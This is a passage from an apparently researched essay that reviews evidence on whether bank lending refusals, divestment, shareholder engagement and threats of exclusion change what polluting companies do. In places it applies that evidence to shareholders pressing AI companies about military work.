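The clearest case of complete replacement comes from Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop customers in disfavoured industries such as payday lending. Green and Vallee cite a study by Sachdeva and colleagues, which found that the affected borrowers fully replaced the lost credit. Green and Vallee attribute this to the campaign reaching only a small number of banks, which left borrowers plenty of others to turn to.

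Sometimes borrowers have no lost loans to replace. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied bank policies against mountaintop-removal mining and found that the policies led to no meaningful changes. According to Green and Vallee, the banks do not seem to have followed them.

Lenders that are not banks can also step in. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2024) examined companies facing cap-and-trade schemes, which make polluters hold permits for their emissions. High emitters got shorter loans at higher interest rates, and "shadow banks", which lend without taking deposits, took part in more of their loans. These effects were concentrated among private companies. The banks were reacting to financial risk rather than a moral objection, but the study shows that shadow banks may take their place.

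There is less evidence that bond markets replace the lost bank loans. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that high emitters' debt from sources other than banks did not change significantly, and that other banks replaced only part of what the committed banks withdrew. In coal, the same banks often arrange the bonds, and their policies usually cover that work too.

Even so, the coal industry as a whole kept raising money. Commercial banks provided it with $385 billion in the three years after the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, according to a campaign groups' count reported in AGH's *Coal and banking, 3 years after COP26* (2025). This doesn't contradict Green and Vallee, who compared coal companies with one another, because some companies can lose finance while the industry's total holds up.

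Pressure can also change who owns a polluting plant. *Sustainability or Greenwashing?* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) covers 888 sales of polluting American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020, and measures the pressure on each owner from investors, rating agencies, politicians and the public. When pressure rose by one standard deviation, the owner became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9% to 31% more likely to close one or to do more to reduce its pollution.

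The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. They were more likely to be privately held and less likely to have an ESG rating, and many already supplied the seller, bought from it or ran a joint venture with it. The seller could therefore keep using the plant's output while its own record improved. Sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply, and their chance of facing enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 7%.

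Pollution did not fall after the sales. Duchin and colleagues found that releases of each toxic chemical changed no differently at sold plants than at plants that stayed with their owners. Sellers might have kept the plants they could clean up, or buyers might have cut production elsewhere, so the researchers also added up pollution across all the buyers' and sellers' plants. That total didn't fall either. This is strong evidence that selling a plant does not clean it up. It is weaker evidence about refused loans, because the pressure on the owners came from many sources and the plants' new owners could presumably still borrow.

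Exposed companies could have undone the coal policies by selling their plants to owners who didn't depend on the same banks. Green and Vallee cite work by Andonov and Rauh, who found limited evidence of such sales. Private, institutional and foreign owners together held only 11% of American coal-fired capacity.

### When refusal had real effects

The evidence is strongest that refusal works better when a company depends on what is being refused, because that evidence comes from comparisons within a single study. The coal policies hit small companies and those that earned most of their money from coal much harder than large or diversified ones. A company that can pay for its projects out of profits has little reason to give in when a bank refuses to lend.

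The evidence that a refusal needs many participants is weaker. Banks representing 60% of coal finance adopted policies restricting coal lending, and the affected companies found no obvious substitutes, whereas Operation Choke Point involved few banks and borrowers replaced them completely. But these cases also differ in industry, period and motive, and no study isolates the effect of the number of banks refusing. Green and Vallee's working paper projected that existing policies would prevent 15 gigatonnes of coal emissions by 2050, and that extending them to every plant would prevent 54, but it calculated these figures from the same estimates and did not separately test the effect of wider participation.

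The number of lenders that refuse is also hard to separate from the number of capable lenders left, which is what matters to a borrower. If 15 of the 20 banks that could finance a project refuse, the borrower can still choose among five, but if two of three refuse, the remaining bank can more or less dictate terms.

A refusal also has to be specific enough for outsiders to check. The coal policies were detailed, and banks with stronger policies made larger cuts. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a much broader and later initiative, and Sastry and colleagues, cited by Kacperczyk and Peydró, found limited evidence that banks changed their lending after joining it.

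### Do joint refusals last?

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, which promised to bring their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Six large American banks left after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The alliance had softened its rules by turning requirements into recommendations, but the remaining members still voted to end it in October 2025.

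Barclays left in August 2025, explaining that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". Each departure makes a joint refusal less attractive to the remaining banks, because borrowers can more easily go elsewhere, so refusing them gives up business for less effect.

Acting together also created a legal risk, because an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone can break competition law, whereas one company can usually choose its customers. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported that some US lawmakers alleged that membership in the alliance breached antitrust rules. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard over their part in similar climate initiatives. Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow*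 says the six American banks left the alliance in the following weeks. The coal policies that Green and Vallee studied carried less of this risk, because each bank announced its own.

By March 2025, Wells Fargo had dropped its net-zero targets, but the other five American banks that left the alliance still had theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The retreat has since spread to banks' own policies. The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, from a research group at the London School of Economics, found that 36 large banks had become less ambitious overall in the past three years, and that some had cancelled commitments and policies.

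Lending and bond sales for fossil fuel companies also rose. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), a report by campaign groups, counted $906 billion from the 65 largest banks in 2025, nearly 8% more than in 2024. Yet 26 of the banks reduced their financing. Barclays cut its financing by about 5% in the year it left the alliance, and BNP Paribas by 28%, while JPMorgan Chase increased its own by 12.5%.

The alliance's collapse doesn't explain the whole increase, because the alliance had never required its members to stop lending to fossil fuel companies and, if Sastry and colleagues are right, hadn't changed their lending much. Its history is better evidence about how long a joint promise lasts once governments turn against it. The timing of the American departures suggests that politics, more than lost profits, drove the retreat. Kacperczyk and Peydró found no significant effect on the profits of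 banks that made early commitments.

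## Does talking to management change what companies do?

When investors sell their shares or banks stop lending, managers often have to guess what would bring them back. Investors who keep their shares can tell managers what they want. Some have given researchers private records that show how often companies did what the investors asked, but these records are much weaker evidence about whether the companies would have done it anyway. Other researchers have measured what companies do rather than what they promise, mostly by tracking pollution from individual plants.

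### How often companies agree

The best-known records come from one large asset manager that contacted American companies between 1999 and 2009. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012) described them in a draft of *Active Ownership*, and Karakaş (2015) summarised the later paper of the same name. The manager typically owned only about 0.1% of a company it contacted. It either warned the company about a problem or asked for a particular change. When the company improved, the manager recorded a milestone, and the researchers counted the whole series of contacts on that issue as a success.

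Of 2,152 such series, involving 613 companies, 18% succeeded. The rate was 24% for corporate governance, which includes executive pay, and 13% for environmental and social issues. Success took an average of about a year and a half from the first contact.

Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2021), in *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance*, found a much higher success rate at a European asset manager with more than $250 billion under management. They studied 847 completed cases at 660 companies worldwide from 2005 to 2014. The manager set an objective at the start of each case, allowed three years to achieve it, and closed 60% of the cases as successes. It worked almost entirely in private, most often by letter or email.

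The threefold gap between the European and American managers' success rates probably overstates how much more persuasive the European manager was. Barko and colleagues studied only finished cases, whereas the American figures count every case still open in mid-2009 as a failure. This way of counting probably explains why the American success rate drops sharply for cases begun from 2007 onwards.

The European manager's standard for success could also be low. After a British retailer banned products made with unsustainable palm oil, the manager asked a French cosmetics company about its own use. The company replied that it used little palm oil and already bought it from sustainable sources. The manager asked it to publish this information and closed the case as a success once it did, although the company did not have to change how it bought palm oil.

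Neither success rate shows how many companies changed because they were asked. Barko and colleagues compared each target with three companies in the same industry that had similar size, valuation, profitability and ESG ratings. A further statistical test gave no sign that the manager had favoured easy targets. These steps help when the researchers compare ratings or sales, but they don't show how much of the 60% success rate resulted from the manager's requests. The manager made no requests of the comparison companies, and nobody recorded how many of them made similar changes unprompted.

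Companies may have changed because of outside events rather than engagement. In the American data, news about the company had appeared in the week before 46.6% of the engagements. Large companies are often in the news, and only some of these stories concerned the same issue as the engagement. But in one example from Dimson and colleagues, the manager first contacted a technology company after Greenpeace had publicly demanded that it become greener. After three contacts, the company adopted a recycling plan and the manager recorded a milestone. It is hard to know how much a shareholder with a tiny stake contributed to that change.

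ESG ratings provide a partial outside check on whether companies changed. Barko and colleagues found that ratings for targets in the lowest quarter improved after the engagement, compared with those of similar companies. A successful engagement was associated with a rise of about 10.6 points, a little under half the typical spread in ratings. Ratings for targets in the highest quarter fell. Barko and colleagues think the engagements revealed both good and bad information.

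Extreme ratings may also drift back towards the average whatever investors do. The comparison companies should drift in the same way only if they started with the same ratings, and theirs were somewhat lower on average than the targets'.

According to Karakaş, targets' shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1% in the year after first contact when the engagement succeeded, and did not react when it failed. The changes may have been profitable. Companies may also be more willing to agree to changes when they are having a good year, in which case the high returns would help explain the success.

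### Joint requests and lead investors

The manager that contacted American companies succeeded with 45.2% of its environmental and social requests when it worked with others and 2.8% when it acted alone, according to *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026). The overall rate was 13%, so only about a quarter of these requests can have been joint. Selection probably explains some of the gap between joint and solo requests, because partners are easiest to find for a request that already has support.

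*Coordinated Engagements* looks at joint requests in more detail, using records from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network founded in 2006 with United Nations support. Between 2007 and 2015, the PRI began 31 projects in which 224 investment organisations approached 960 companies. On average, an engagement involved 26 investors and lasted about two years. For most projects, the PRI and the investors scored each company before and after the engagement, and counted any increase as a success.

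In about half of the projects, all the investors had equal responsibilities. In the rest, one or more lead investors organised the work and dealt with the company while the others supported them. Engagements succeeded 72.6% of the time with a lead investor and 32.8% without one. After adjusting for differences among the companies and investor groups, Dimson and colleagues estimated that having a lead investor raised the success rate by 23 to 31 percentage points.

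Leaders might help because every shareholder gains if a company improves, and each would prefer somebody else to do the research and attend the meetings. The groups without a leader were larger, but nobody in them had clear responsibility for this work. Leaders also tended to know more about the company. A participating investor was 22 percentage points more likely to lead when the target was in its own country, and engagements with a local leader succeeded more often, especially in countries where outsiders struggle to get information about companies.

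PRI staff decided which projects would have leaders, which reduces one kind of selection problem because investors could not volunteer to lead only the easy projects. But no project that began before 2010 had a leader, and almost every project that began after mid-2012 did. Comparing projects with and without leaders therefore largely means comparing later years with earlier ones, and companies may have become more willing to act on environmental and social issues over that period for other reasons.

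The results of individual projects make this worry more serious. In a project on climate lobbying, every company counted as a success, and Dimson and colleagues attribute this to worldwide support for limiting global warming to 2°C. If they are right, many of those companies might have changed position without hearing from the PRI. The investors also approached companies that already had better ESG ratings than their peers. A lead investor probably helps, but the benefit could easily be smaller than 23 points.

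| Engagements | Number with a recorded outcome | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager, US companies: governance | 900 | Company reached a milestone | 24% |
| One manager, US companies: environmental and social | 1,252 | Company reached a milestone | 13% |
| European manager, companies worldwide | 847 | Company met the objective set at the start | 60% |
| PRI projects, all | 1,077 | Company's score rose | 52.7% |
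| PRI projects with a lead investor | Part of the 1,077 | Company's score rose | 72.6% |
| PRI projects without a lead investor | Part of the 1,077 | Company's score rose | 32.8% |

### A campaign followed by less pollution

The best evidence that shareholder pressure changes conduct comes from New York City's pension funds. In November 2014, they announced that they were filing shareholder proposals at many companies at once, asking for "proxy access", which gives long-term shareholders the right to nominate directors. They chose some companies because of climate change and others because of executive pay or a lack of diversity on the board. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) examined what happened to pollution at the companies chosen for environmental reasons, which were 62 of the 181 cases.

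This study deals with the selection problem better than the others because the researchers know how the funds chose their targets. City officials told them that the funds had used a published list of the publicly traded companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves. The funds were therefore not picking the companies most willing to reform. They also didn't reveal their choices in advance, so managers couldn't prepare.

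Naaraayanan and colleagues paired each company the funds targeted with an untargeted one in the same broad industry that had similar profitability, valuation and ESG ratings, although the targets were still larger. They compared the two groups' plants from three years before the campaign reached each target to three years after. Toxic chemical releases had followed similar trends at both groups of plants before the campaign. Afterwards, releases per dollar of sales fell by about 15% at the targets' plants relative to the others.

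The targets achieved this while their plants' output stayed about the same, and the result held when the researchers left out companies that went bankrupt and plants that reported no emissions. The plants modified equipment, improved operating practices and installed systems to prevent leaks. Power plants, which have to report their spending on pollution control, spent more on it.

Lower emissions at individual plants are better evidence of improvement than a fall in a company's total emissions, because a company can reduce its total by selling a dirty plant. Institutional Investor's *Are Hedge Funds Good at Being Green* reports a study of companies targeted by activist hedge funds. The companies' total toxic emissions fell by more than 40%, but emissions at individual plants fell by only 20%. The researchers took the difference as a sign that the companies had closed or sold some plants.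 Pollution from any plants they sold may have continued under new owners, as it did after the plant sales that Duchin and colleagues studied.

The New York campaign reduced its targets' profits, and their share prices fell when most investors learned of the proposals. An abstract of an earlier version of the paper, by Naaraayanan and colleagues, reported no such cost, so the finding has changed. If the newer version is right, the campaign is more likely to have caused the improvement, because managers had less reason to spend the money unprompted.

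Some doubts remain. Oil prices began to collapse in 2014, which would have affected owners of oil reserves more than many of the companies paired with them. That might explain the results, although the lack of any change in output makes this less likely. Air monitors within two miles of the targets' plants recorded a 29.5% fall in fine particles, which is useful evidence because companies do not report these readings themselves. But the fall seems too large, since traffic and heating also produce particles and the plants cut their toxic releases by only about half that percentage.

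The campaign also went well beyond conversation. Shareholders who can nominate directors can threaten managers' positions, and the targeted companies' regulatory filings show that they saw the campaign as a serious threat. Most of the companies agreed to proxy access without a vote. The study is therefore good evidence that coordinated pressure works when it threatens managers' positions, but weaker evidence that a polite letter from a small shareholder would.

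### Do greener owners make companies greener?

Many investors never run a campaign, but companies may still pay attention to who owns their shares. This is hard to test because investors choose what to own. The responsible funds that Heath and colleagues studied bought shares in companies that already behaved well, and did not improve their behavior. Suppose a fund buys only companies that emit 50 tonnes per $1 million of revenue, when the average is 100. Three years later, its companies still emit 50 tonnes. A researcher who then compared them with the average company would wrongly credit the fund with halving emissions.

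In *Influence without Activism*, Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) studied changes in emissions at 5,241 American industrial facilities between 2010 and 2021. They measured how much of each parent company state public pension funds owned, and called a fund "green" if Democrats controlled its board or its state's governorship. This classification is crude, but the green funds did use more climate-related language in their annual reports.

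When green funds owned one percentage point more of a company, its facilities' emissions fell by about 3% more over the next four years. That is a fairly large effect for such a small stake, but green funds owned only 0.9% of the average company, so an extra point would more than double their holding. Ownership by Republican-controlled funds was not associated with falling emissions, which suggests that the owners' preferences mattered, not just the presence of a pension fund.

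A fund might still have bought shares in companies that were about to cut emissions. Kahn and colleagues therefore used two sources of change in green funds' holdings that were largely unrelated to companies' plans. Elections can turn a fund green without it buying any shares. Funds also buy more listed shares after their property, bonds and private investments do well, to restore their usual mix of assets. When they replaced actual ownership with the ownership predicted from these investment returns, the estimated effect was much the same.

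This second method predicts a fund's holding from what it owned the year before, adjusted for returns on other investments, so differences between companies still largely reflect the fund's earlier choices about what to buy. But the result held when Kahn and colleagues compared each facility only with itself over time. They also controlled for the party of the governor in each facility's state, since state climate policy could otherwise explain the pattern.

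How the funds influenced companies is less clear. Companies with more green ownership did not face more environmental shareholder proposals, and green funds were not consistently more likely to vote against management. Kahn and colleagues suggest that managers learn what large investors want through private conversations. The effect on emissions came mainly from the three largest funds, two in California and one in New York. These were also the only funds to use a regulatory filing that let them communicate with other shareholders about votes. An extra percentage point of ownership by these funds was associated with a 5.9% fall in emissions. The estimate for smaller funds was close to zero, but ownership by large and small funds was so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects well.

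The emissions cuts may have helped the climate less than they appear to. At power plants that reduced emissions, electricity output fell by about the same proportion. If people use as much electricity as before, other plants have to make up the difference, and they may burn coal or gas. However, Kahn and colleagues documented this pattern among all the power plants that cut emissions, and did not show that green ownership caused the fall in output. They also found no increase in green patents or in sales of polluting facilities.

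This study and the New York one also differ on toxic chemicals. Kahn and colleagues found no consistent reduction in chemicals such as lead and ammonia, and concluded that companies respond to what investors talk about, which is mostly carbon. In the New York study, Naaraayanan and colleagues found that toxic chemicals fell after a campaign about climate change. The findings are compatible, because cleaner equipment can reduce both carbon and toxic chemicals, and the New York funds applied far more pressure. But together they make it harder to say exactly what companies were responding to.

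### The three largest index managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, together own about a fifth of the average company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If the size of a stake determined influence, they should have more than any other investor. Azar and colleagues argued in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021) that the Big Three concentrated their engagement on heavy polluters, and that companies in which they held larger stakes later had lower emissions.

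The selection problem is serious here, even though index funds have little say over which shares they buy. A company's size and index membership affect how much of it the Big Three own, and large companies in major indices also face more attention from regulators and the press. Kahn and colleagues included Big Three ownership in their analysis of American facilities and found no significant relationship between it and emissions.

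*Big Three (Dis)Engagements* (Aggarwal, Litov and Rajgopal, 2023) is even more sceptical. Aggarwal and colleagues collected the lists of companies that the three managers said they had engaged with, starting in 2014 for State Street, 2018 for BlackRock and 2019 for Vanguard. Azar and colleagues' engagement data had covered a year at most. With the longer record, the paper found no significant link between a company's emissions and its chance of being on a list.

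Financial performance didn't predict which companies the managers contacted either, although all three say they engage to protect the value of their clients' investments. They were more likely to contact companies in which they owned a larger share or that made up more of their portfolios. Otherwise, their choices looked fairly close to random.

The Big Three did not become more likely to vote against management at companies after contacting them. Aggarwal and colleagues also did not find later changes in chief executives' pay, the number of women on boards or the use of dual-class shares. Share prices fell by 0.1% to 0.5% when the Big Three published their lists, but soon recovered.

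Staffing may explain much of this. BlackRock reportedly had about a dozen people monitoring American companies and choosing whom to contact, while the firm as a whole engaged with thousands of companies a year. If 12 people shared 2,000 companies equally, they could spend about a day and a half a year on each one. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that staff work through a checklist and count a brief exchange with management as a success.

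This is strong evidence that a large shareholder doesn't get results just by holding meetings, but weaker evidence that the Big Three never influence anyone. An asset manager has no reason to vote against a company that has just agreed to the manager's request, so the lack of hostile votes could partly reflect success. Managers who worry about climate risk may also have good reason to contact companies with good financial results. And the study looked for later changes in governance, so it could have missed changes in environmental policy.

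### Disclosure and action

Companies agree to publish information more readily than they agree to change what they do. Barko and colleagues sorted the European manager's requests into requests for transparency and requests for "reorganization", such as new environmental technology or changes to the board. Requests for reorganization were 16.3 percentage points less likely to succeed, after adjusting for differences between the companies. About half of the requests were for reorganization, and 60% of all requests succeeded, which implies success rates of roughly 52% for reorganization and 68% for transparency.

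The gap is smaller than cynics might expect, since about half of the requests for real change still succeeded in the manager's judgement. But companies have an incentive to do just enough to satisfy the manager. Cundill, Smart and Wilson (2017), in *Non-Financial Shareholder Activism*, distinguish between substantive responses, which change a company's operations, and symbolic ones, which only appear to. A symbolic response can be worse than a refusal, because shareholders who think they have won will stop asking.

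Companies can easily report information that they already have and that won't shock outsiders, but other disclosures can be harder. In the records on American companies, fewer than 10% of requests about sustainability management and reporting succeeded, a lower rate than for environmental management or labour standards. One of the PRI's projects asked companies to disclose their effect on forests, and none counted as a success, because they lacked the data that the reporting framework required.

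This evidence suggests that shareholders in an AI company would find it easier to persuade the company to publish a report about its military customers than to limit how those customers use its products. In some cases secrecy could make the opposite true, because a company that cannot legally describe a classified contract might find it easier to adopt a general policy.

### Which requests succeed

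Cost explains part of the pattern, but companies sometimes agree to expensive changes. The companies targeted by the New York pension funds spent money on cleaner plants and earned lower profits. The funds had a public campaign with many allies and a way to threaten directors' seats, advantages the European manager usually lacked.

Being specific also seems to help. Companies that the New York funds targeted over pay or diversity did not reduce their pollution, so investor attention alone was not enough. Managers can act more easily on a specific complaint, and investors can more easily check whether anything changed.

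The evidence that financially relevant requests do better is more indirect. Governance requests, which usually concern shareholders' own interests, succeeded nearly twice as often as environmental and social ones at the American companies. Barko and colleagues found that companies were more likely to agree to governance requests after a year of poor share returns, when managers had most reason to fear dissatisfied investors. Poor returns did not make companies more likely to agree to environmental or social requests.

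In both managers' records, the size of the investor's stake did not reliably predict success, perhaps because the stake was nearly always tiny. An investor's prominence may matter more, judging by the three large pension funds in Kahn and colleagues' study, and the PRI data suggest that having a local leader helps. The Big Three are larger than any of these investors but seem to have achieved less, so an investor's size probably helps only when the investor uses it.

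Companies were also more likely to comply if they had good ratings, a record of agreeing to requests, or a reputation to protect. Many of these might have changed without being asked, so choosing them may raise an investor's success rate more than its influence. Requests were less likely to succeed at companies that had a controlling shareholder or were growing rapidly. Alphabet and Meta are hard targets because their founders control most of the votes, and most leading AI developers are hard targets because they are growing rapidly.

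Requests that threaten a company's main business have succeeded least often. In the records on American companies, the manager made more contacts per case about human rights than about almost any other issue, but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Human rights complaints often concern where a company operates or whom it supplies, so it may have to give up revenue to satisfy them. The New York targets cleaned up their plants but did not cut production. The power plants in Kahn and colleagues' study may be an exception, if green ownership was the reason they cut output.

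How strongly an AI company resists a request to limit military work should therefore depend partly on how much of its business is at stake. A company that earns 2% of its revenue from armed forces could drop a contract at about the cost of a modest pollution control programme, but a company built to sell to armed forces would be giving up the business that attracted its shareholders.

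## Does a credible threat to leave make engagement stronger?

Managers can often refuse a shareholder's request without losing anything. A threat to sell might give them a reason to agree, but an investor who carries it out gives up the right to vote and probably the chance to be heard. Economists have modeled this choice in detail but have tested those models much less.

### Why a small shareholder would vote for reform

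*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling in a model where every company is either dirty or pays a fixed cost to become clean. The harm from a dirty company is spread across so many people that no investor notices their own share of it, so purely selfish investors would do nothing. But some investors give a little weight to other people's welfare. A weight of 0.1 means they value a $10 gain to others as much as $1 for themselves. Shareholders vote on whether the company should become clean. Each votes for the outcome they prefer, and the majority's decision binds the company.

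A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes for reform if

*w* × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *c*] > *s* × *c*

Here *w* is the weight on other people's welfare, *h* is the harm the reform prevents and *c* is the reform's cost. The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. The bracket is the gain to everyone else minus what the other shareholders pay.

Suppose a reform costs $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm. A shareholder with 0.001% of the shares would lose $1,000, while everyone else would gain about $200 million. This shareholder votes for the reform if they value a dollar for someone else at more than one 200,000th of a dollar of their own. Larger owners have to care much more:

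| Share of the company | Owner's loss | Net gain to everyone else | Weight needed to vote for reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $1,000 | $200 million | 0.000005 |
| 20% | $20 million | $220 million | 0.09 |
| 100% | $100 million | $300 million | 0.33 |

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont, which in 1984 decided against spending $19 million on incinerators that would have kept a toxic chemical, PFOA, out of the Ohio River. A later estimate put the social cost of the pollution at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. An investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have lost 19 cents. (There is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

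Voting on many companies at once doesn't change the calculation much. Someone with the same small stake in 1,000 such companies would lose $1 million if all of them reformed, but the gain to others would also be 1,000 times larger. They might still vote no, because losing $1 million can hurt more than 1,000 times as much as losing $1,000. Voters who count the harm but ignore the cost to other shareholders would make the opposite mistake and support a reform that costs $400 million but prevents only $300 million of harm.

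Investors must care far more about others to sell than to vote for reform. In the model, sellers move their money into reformed companies, which cost as much to buy as dirty ones but earn less because they have paid for the reform. Each seller bears the whole of that lower return, whereas a voter shares the cost with every other owner. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody will sell unless the weight they give to others, multiplied by the harm, is at least three-quarters of the cost of reform. If every company faced the choice in the example, an investor would need a weight of at least 0.25 to sell, about 50,000 times what the small shareholder needs to vote for reform. Even then, if 10% of investors sold, fewer than 10% of companies would reform.

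Selling works better than voting if most shareholders are entirely selfish, because they would vote down every reform. Selling may also spread, since each shareholder who sells makes selling more worthwhile for others who care enough. But sellers can push companies into reforms that cost more than the harm they prevent, which voters in the model would reject.

### When voice is only a request

The advantage of voting in this model depends on the majority's decision binding the company. Broccardo and colleagues assumed this and set existing company law aside. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) points out that no such binding vote currently exists.

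In *Socially-Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior*, Fox and Patel (2026) explain that under American law, managers make business decisions and shareholders elect the directors who oversee them. A shareholder who wants one reform must choose between candidates for the whole board, usually with little information and little chance of affecting the result. Managers also have reasons to keep the share price up, including their own pay and the risk of a takeover. Fox and Patel conclude that investors willing to sacrifice returns have no significant effect through elections or managers' incentives. That conclusion seems too strong given the New York pension funds' campaign, in which companies facing the prospect of new directors later had cleaner plants and lower profits.

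They also oppose making such votes binding. Campaigns to inform and mobilise shareholders would draw effort away from ordinary politics, where one law can change a whole industry. Managers would also need more freedom from shareholder pressure to carry out unprofitable reforms, and could use that freedom to benefit themselves.

Voice keeps some of its advantage even when a company can refuse. If the company agrees, all its owners share the cost of the reform, so the people who asked for it pay little beyond the cost of their campaign. Suppose a campaign for the $100 million reform costs $1 million. If a binding vote is sure to pass, each dollar spent on the campaign buys $200 of net benefit, and anyone with a weight above 0.005 should be willing to contribute. If the campaign has only a 10% chance of changing the company's decision, each dollar buys an expected $20, and the necessary weight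 rises to 0.05, still well below the 0.25 needed for selling.

On these figures, asking loses its advantage when the chance of changing the decision falls below 2%. The activist fund Engine No. 1 spent $30 million to place three directors on Exxon's board, and a campaign that expensive would need a 60% chance of winning the reform in the example. The success rates investors report are higher than their chances of changing a decision, because they include companies that would have changed anyway.

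Even a binding vote would not help at a company with a controlling owner, such as Meta. Broccardo and colleagues add that founders who foresee pressure from socially responsible shareholders may adopt dual-class shares to prevent it.

### Selling only the companies that refuse to improve

Edmans and colleagues compare blanket exclusion of an industry with a conditional policy, in which a large investor buys a harmful company's shares only if the company takes some corrective action. Blanket exclusion makes it harder for the company to grow, but gives it no reason to improve, since the investor will stay away whatever it does. In a plain-language account of their model, they draw an analogy with executive pay. Many investors want chief executives' pay to depend on environmental and social performance, but an investor who excludes a whole industry offers its companies no such reward for improving.

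The drawback of a conditional exclusion is that it helps a harmful company expand. Suppose a company would produce 95 units of output if the investor excluded it and 105 if the investor bought its shares, and each unit does $1 million of harm. Excluding the company leaves $95 million of harm. If the investor's offer to buy shares persuades the company to cut the harm per unit by 20%, the total falls to $84 million. But if the only available reform cuts harm per unit by 5%, the total is about $100 million, and exclusion works better. Edmans and colleagues suggest that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, whose harm is difficult to reduce, while a conditional policy may suit fossil fuel companies, which can develop cleaner energy.

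The offer also has to be worth more to the company than the reform costs. In the simplest version of the model, managers care only about the share price. They will reform if

*f* × *D* ≥ *c*

where *f* is the extra fraction of the company that the investor promises to hold, *D* is the discount that other investors would demand for bearing all of the company's risk, and *c* is the cost of the reform. If the discount is $500 million and the reform costs $100 million, the investor must promise to hold an extra 20% of the company.

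Conditional exclusion therefore relies on the same small effect on share prices that limits ordinary divestment. In the earlier example, the departure of investors with 10% of all wealth reduced a $10 billion company's value by about $30 million. Their promise to return would be worth about the same, which could cover the cost of a modest usage restriction but not of a $100 million reform. Both policies also weaken when other investors buy the excluded shares. When Edmans and colleagues add a trader who buys underpriced shares purely for profit, blanket exclusion loses more of its effect than conditional exclusion.

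Managers may also not believe the offer. Once a company has reformed, an investor who cares only about reducing harm has no reason to buy its shares, because the company is still harmful and buying them would help it grow. Managers who foresee this won't reform. An investor who also wants profits is more believable, since the shares are worth buying anyway. In a revised abstract, Edmans and colleagues report that when investors cannot commit in advance, companies reform only if investors' social concern is neither too weak nor too strong. In the 2024 version, they found that better disclosure helps investors reward reform, but in the revised abstract they warn that it can backfire by making share prices reflect the cost of reform more fully.

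In other models, the timing of rewards matters. The University of Rochester describes research, co-written by the economist Kopytov, in which a polluting company's owner gains by waiting. The owner can sell the company to an ordinary financial investor, who later sells it to socially responsible investors at a higher price. As a remedy, Kopytov proposes that socially responsible investors publicly commit to paying a premium for companies that have already cleaned up.

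Investors who leave could also make engagement more profitable for those who stay. *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?* (Dasgupta, Jenter and colleagues, 2026) models funds that exclude dirty companies alongside funds that buy such companies and clean them up. In the model, the funds that clean up companies can make a profit only because the excluding funds exist, presumably because exclusion makes dirty companies cheaper to buy and clean ones more valuable to sell. None of these models measures how often real companies behave this way.

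### An experiment with a threat of exclusion

The best data come from a randomised experiment in *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024). The researchers worked with an index provider that compiles stock market indices for climate-conscious funds. Under its published rules, companies that had not committed to a science-based climate target would gradually lose weight in the indices and drop out entirely from March 2025. The provider could write to only 300 of the 1,227 companies without a commitment, so the researchers chose them at random within each country. The provider's chief executive then wrote to the board chair of each chosen company, explaining the rule and asking for a commitment by the end of 2022.

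After a year, 21.0% of the companies that received the letter had made a commitment, compared with 15.7% of the others. If the letter had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The gap implies that the letters produced about 16 extra commitments, though that estimate is very uncertain. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the comparison avoids the selection problem that affects asset managers' records.

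Heeb and Kölbel conclude that voice and exit work better together, but their experiment supports only half of that claim. All 1,227 companies faced the same exclusion rule, whether or not they got a letter, so the results show that explaining a threat makes it more effective. The experiment couldn't test whether a threat makes a letter more effective, because every company that received a letter also faced the threat. That test would require a third group of companies that received the same request with no mention of exclusion and faced no such rule.

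The financial threat was also very small. Funds that directly tracked the provider's indices held somewhat more than $100 million. Spread evenly over the 1,964 companies in the indices, $100 million is about $51,000 each, while the average company in the experiment was worth more than $23 billion. Institutions managing several trillion dollars had licensed the indices, but the researchers did not know how much of that money tracked the indices. Some companies may have overestimated the sum or expected other investors to adopt similar rules. Others may have disliked the idea of being publicly excluded.

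The letter's request was also easy to meet, since a company could commit by sending a short form letter and then had two years to produce a target. After one year, 4.0% of the companies that received the provider's letter had a verified target, compared with 4.5% of the rest. The researchers had also left out 63 companies that a large investor coalition was already pressing, so the results don't cover the biggest emitters.

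Later results are more impressive. Kölbel and Heeb's *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper first issued in 2024 and since updated, reports that the letter raised the share of companies with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points within two years. It also reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years, with no detectable effect on their value. The emissions result is surprisingly large. If the letter had affected only the extra 6.4% of companies, the average cut across all recipients could not exceed 6.4%, even if those companies eliminated their emissions. Either the letter also affected other companies, including those that would have committed anyway or never did, or the estimate is too high.

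### Evidence on rewards and escalation

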